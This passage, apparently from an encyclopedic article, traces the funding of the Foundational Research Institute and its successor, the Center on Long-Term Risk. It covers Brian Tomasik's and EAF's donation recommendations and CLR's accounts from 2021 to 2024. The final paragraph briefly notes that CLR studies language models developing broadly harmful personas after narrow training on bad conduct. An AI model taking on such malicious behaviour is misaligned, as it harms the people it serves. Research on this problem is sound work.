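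By late 2018 donors could no longer reserve a gift for FRI, although EAF said it might make exceptions for large donations. EAF's plans for 2019 included research on bargaining between AI systems and on preventing conflicts that involve them, as well as grants to outside researchers, career advice and fundraising for other charities. Its $925,000 budget, which allowed for 12 full-time posts, therefore covered much more than FRI's research.

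The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) sought to raise $400,000 by the end of 2018. It already had $1.4 million in reserve, enough for about 18 months, and wanted enough for 24. Any surplus would probably go to the EAF Fund, which made grants to other researchers and organisations. EAF told undecided donors that its much improved finances were a reason to give elsewhere that year. It still considered itself the best choice for people with suffering-focused views who wanted to improve the long-term future.

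EAF's main worry was its dependence on "a very small number of donors" for 80% of its funding. If its annual income roughly matched its planned 2019 spending, those donors were giving around $740,000 a year. That is almost six times the $126,000 left over from Tomasik's donations since 2009, so Tomasik is unlikely to have been one of EAF's main donors by then. EAF had approached several major philanthropists, but most of those conversations had not yet led to funding.

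Open Philanthropy became a major funder in 2019, when it recommended a grant of $1,000,000 over two years for some of EAF's research and general operations. The grant appears next to one from July 2019 in a list Open Philanthropy published, which suggests that it dates from around the middle of the year. Spread evenly over the two years, it would have covered more than half of EAF's planned budget for 2019.

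Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work. It considered the work speculative and thought that careless communication about it could be counterproductive. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar groups to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. Tomasik had already recommended a similar compromise over space colonization.

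## Tomasik's recommendations and the institute's later funders, 2014 to 2026

Tomasik also recommended FRI to other donors. Grilo's copy of *My Donation Recommendations*, a page on the merits and drawbacks of a few charities, includes a 2018 summary in which Tomasik named FRI as the top choice for people with similar values. The summary calls this the current choice, so Tomasik may have ranked the charities differently when the page first appeared in 2014.

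### Praise and doubts

When Tomasik endorsed a charity, he usually also gave a reason to doubt it. On a 2014 companion page on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he evaluated three kinds of organisation that had once seemed worth supporting.

| Organisation | Overall effect | In favour | Against, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very positive, with high variance | Its research on crucial considerations can help people who want to reduce suffering | Much of the ethics it promotes has a different focus, and some of it conflicts with reducing suffering |
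| Vegetarian outreach | Positive, with high variance | Spreads the idea that animal suffering matters | May encourage support for wilderness; the effect on wild animals is unclear |
| Environmental preservation | Often probably negative | Saving natural resources may make future cooperation easier | Preserves habitats where wild animals suffer |

Tomasik had doubts about vegetarian outreach partly because of the vegetarians and vegans he had met outside rationalist circles. They always wanted to preserve the environment and were usually more appalled than meat-eaters by the idea that life in the wild is mostly suffering.

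Animal Ethics seemed to Tomasik "a relatively safe bet". It hoped to start welfare biology, an academic field that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed for studying the wellbeing of wild animals. Tomasik was less sure about the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, because its work on dangers other than AI might increase suffering. Helping civilization recover from a disaster seemed to him "quite harmful", presumably because a recovered civilization could colonize space.

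### Recommending one's own institute

Tomasik told readers of the 2018 summary about co-founding FRI and volunteering for it, so they could discount the recommendation and knew that Tomasik was not protecting a salary. But Tomasik still stood to gain in other ways, since money for FRI paid for colleagues to work on questions that Tomasik had chosen, and FRI's success would reflect well on its co-founder.

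Even with the disclosure, Tomasik's ranking of FRI, however honest, adds little to the argument for research on future suffering. Tomasik helped start FRI because such research seemed more valuable than the alternatives, and someone who believes that will probably rank the institute first whether or not it is well run. Tomasik did, however, know more about FRI's staff and plans than an outside donor could.

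FRI also had little competition for donors with Tomasik's values, because it was then the only institute focused on s-risks. Calling it the best choice for those donors was therefore a weaker recommendation than it sounds.

### EAF's advice in 2018

EAF had a more direct conflict of interest, since it had paid staff and put itself first in *Donation Recommendations 2018*. It called its own work "still the best bet" for people who shared its focus, because nobody had yet found specific projects that would reliably reduce s-risks. Its next choice was the EAF Fund, which it had started that year. The fund had so far supported the research group Rethink Priorities and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

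EAF gave two reasons for preferring gifts to itself. It had promised never to spend the fund on its own work, but it could always move part of its own budget into the fund. It also thought research into how to reduce s-risks was more urgent than money for particular projects. It made an exception for gifts to the fund that a matching campaign was doubling, because it thought a doubled gift there probably did more good than an ordinary gift to EAF.

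MIRI came third, as the best choice for someone who wanted to support a specific outside organisation. Tomasik had endorsed MIRI in the hope of compromise, but EAF's reason was narrower. It thought MIRI's work on agent foundations, the basic theory of how an AI system reasons and chooses, was the approach to AI alignment most likely to produce safeguards against the worst outcomes.

EAF acknowledged that this advice would not suit everyone. It thought very good futures were about 100 times more likely than very bad ones, so the two carry equal weight only for someone who considers a very bad future 100 times as bad as a very good one is good. Anyone who sees a smaller difference would need another reason to prioritize s-risks, such as believing that they are easier to prevent or that too few people work on them.

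### Did the recommendation bring in money?

No published source links a particular donation to Tomasik's recommendation. In *Best places to donate*, an EA Forum discussion, a donor who gave equal monthly amounts to five charities asked for comments, and a reader passed on Tomasik's advice to support CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), another group that researches s-risks. The recommendation reached this donor, but that is not evidence that the donor followed it.

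From early 2014, Tomasik advertised several organisations through Google Grants, which gives charities free search advertisements. By September 2015, according to Grilo's copy of Tomasik's notes, the advertisements had brought many visitors but no major donors or promising future employees. Tomasik suspected that the best people mostly belonged to close social circles, where personal contact works better. This fits the claim in the résumé that Tomasik raised FRI's entire 2015 budget, which probably required only a few donors.

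In an appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk credited Tomasik with much of the "pioneering thinking" of its early years. It also quoted testimonials from people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Rethink Priorities. Tomasik's reputation for ideas may well have helped the institute raise money, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Giving to animals instead

In a note dated 27 June 2022, Tomasik ranked CRS first and CLR a close second for reducing expected suffering over the long run. Tomasik thought both did important work but CRS needed money more. The change is some evidence that Tomasik did not favour the institute merely out of loyalty. However, Tomasik advised both organisations, so neither choice was independent. The comparison may soon have become outdated, because CLR reported a funding shortfall before the end of the year.

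According to the note, Tomasik planned instead to give personal wealth over time to charities that work mainly or entirely on animal welfare. Because research on the far future can feel very abstract and may do harm, Tomasik wanted to spend some resources on reducing suffering in the short run, to avoid the feeling of "possibly wasting my life on excessive speculation".

If CRS does the most good per dollar, and the gift is too small to change that, a donor who wants only to maximize expected benefit should give every dollar to CRS instead of splitting resources this way. Tomasik did not claim that animal charities had a higher expected value. Tomasik's reason for the split was partly about motivation, so a donor without the same worry could follow the recommendation and ignore Tomasik's own plan.

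Someone who shares Tomasik's doubts has more reason to copy the plan. EAF had argued in 2018 that the best reason to fund work on wild animals was the belief that attempts to influence the long-term future would fail. Tomasik did not go that far, and continued to give both s-risk organisations unpaid advice. But choosing animal welfare for the money suggests that Tomasik found the argument for s-risk research less compelling as a reason to donate to it than as a reason to work on it.

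Tomasik's favourite charity was the Humane Slaughter Association, which develops and promotes less painful ways of killing animals. In *Why I support the Humane Slaughter Association*, Tomasik (2015) conservatively estimated that it may have prevented one painful fish death for every $50 donated, and said the true cost might be at least ten times lower. The charity spent only about half a million dollars a year.

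Tomasik came to prefer it to the online vegetarian advertising of 2012, seemingly more because of side effects than because of these numbers. At his earlier estimate of 120 days of factory-farm suffering prevented per dollar, $50 of advertising would prevent 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. One painful fish death, or even ten, seems small by comparison. Both figures are rough, though, and the fish estimate leaves out other animals.

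Tomasik had come to prefer improving farm animals' lives over reducing meat consumption, because it was unclear whether eating less meat increases or reduces wild animal suffering. Promoting humane slaughter also seemed less likely than most animal advocacy to spread the belief that people should leave nature alone. He still saw risks, including the charity's possible effect on consumers.

In the 2022 note, Tomasik also praised many of the charities supported by the EA Funds Animal Welfare Fund and mentioned small gifts to Animal Ethics, without giving amounts. In July 2026, the home page of his Essays on Reducing Suffering still listed CLR, CRS, Animal Ethics and the Humane Slaughter Association as doing important work. It did not rank them or mention new plans for personal donations.

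### From Swiss project to British charity

FRI changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page. In its announcement, CLR also retired the EAF brand, except in the names of legal entities. CLR registered as a charity in England and Wales on 7 July 2021, about six months before it took over the research. EAF continued to collect donations for CLR until 2024, when EAF began to wind up and passed money on to CLR.

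The appeal for 2023 came a year after the move. CLR blamed its shortfall on "recent events". It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which left it with enough money for six months. It wanted at least $750,000, to last nine months while it applied for a large institutional grant. Its main goal was $2.17 million, enough to last twelve months and reverse some of the cuts.

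The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) finances look healthier in its accounts than in its appeal. The figures below come from its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) and *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), the second of which CLR signed in October 2025. Related parties are people or organisations with close ties to those who run the charity.

| Period | Income | Spending | Income from related parties |
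|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2021 to 31 December 2022 | £3,375,082 | £1,720,947 | £2,731,439 |
| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 | £1,631,234 |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 | £471,584 |

CLR thus ended 2022 with a surplus of £1.65 million, but about a third of that was tied up in fixed assets, nearly all of them improvements to the London office. CLR had £914,356 in the bank. Excluding depreciation, it spent about £143,000 a month in 2023, so the cash would have lasted a little over six months, much as the appeal said.

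The Charity Commission's public summary, *Financial history*, lists income of £3.38 million under 2022, £3.04 million under 2023 and £2.31 million under 2024. The 2022 figure covers almost 18 months and averages about £190,000 a month, compared with £254,000 in 2023 and £193,000 in 2024. Monthly income may therefore have risen in 2023 before falling, unless most of the early money arrived after CLR began its work in 2022.

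Office costs made up about £994,000, or 42%, of CLR's spending in 2024. These were rent and maintenance, a provision for repairs to the old premises, and the last of the write-off on improvements and furniture. Staff cost £856,649. CLR left the office that year, and its remaining lease commitments fell from £417,047 to £57,600, so it could spend much less in 2025 without reducing its research.

### Who pays now

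In October 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk named these sources of funding:

- individual donors
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit called Polaris Ventures until early 2025
- Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- Community Foundation Ireland

CLR does not say how much each of them gave. Related parties supplied 81% of its income in the first period, 54% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. CLR does not name them in its accounts, but EAF and Macroscopic Ventures are likely candidates, because CLR describes both as affiliates and has advised both on grants. If so, CLR now depends less on organisations close to it than it did at the start.

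The accounts also suggest that Tomasik gave CLR little or nothing directly in 2023, when it recorded £3.02 million in grants but only £8,904 in donations. CLR received another £2,207 in Gift Aid, a tax refund worth a quarter of what a UK taxpayer gives. If the refund relates to that year's gifts, UK taxpayers gave about £8,828 of the £8,904, so almost none of it could have come from an American donor like Tomasik. Donations rose to £172,252 in 2024, but the accounts don't name the donors. In either year, a gift made through EAF could have been recorded as a grant.

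By 2024, even a generous individual would have made little difference to CLR's budget. The roughly $200,000 that Tomasik reported giving to all charities since 2009 would have covered less than a month of its spending that year.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now studies why language models sometimes develop malicious personas, meaning broadly harmful patterns of behaviour, after training on narrow examples of bad conduct. It also works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave every side at least as well off as before, whatever the outcome. In a third project, it examines when such interventions might backfire. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR sought $400,000 to hire more researchers and a community coordinator in 2026, pay for computing and keep a year's spending in reserve.
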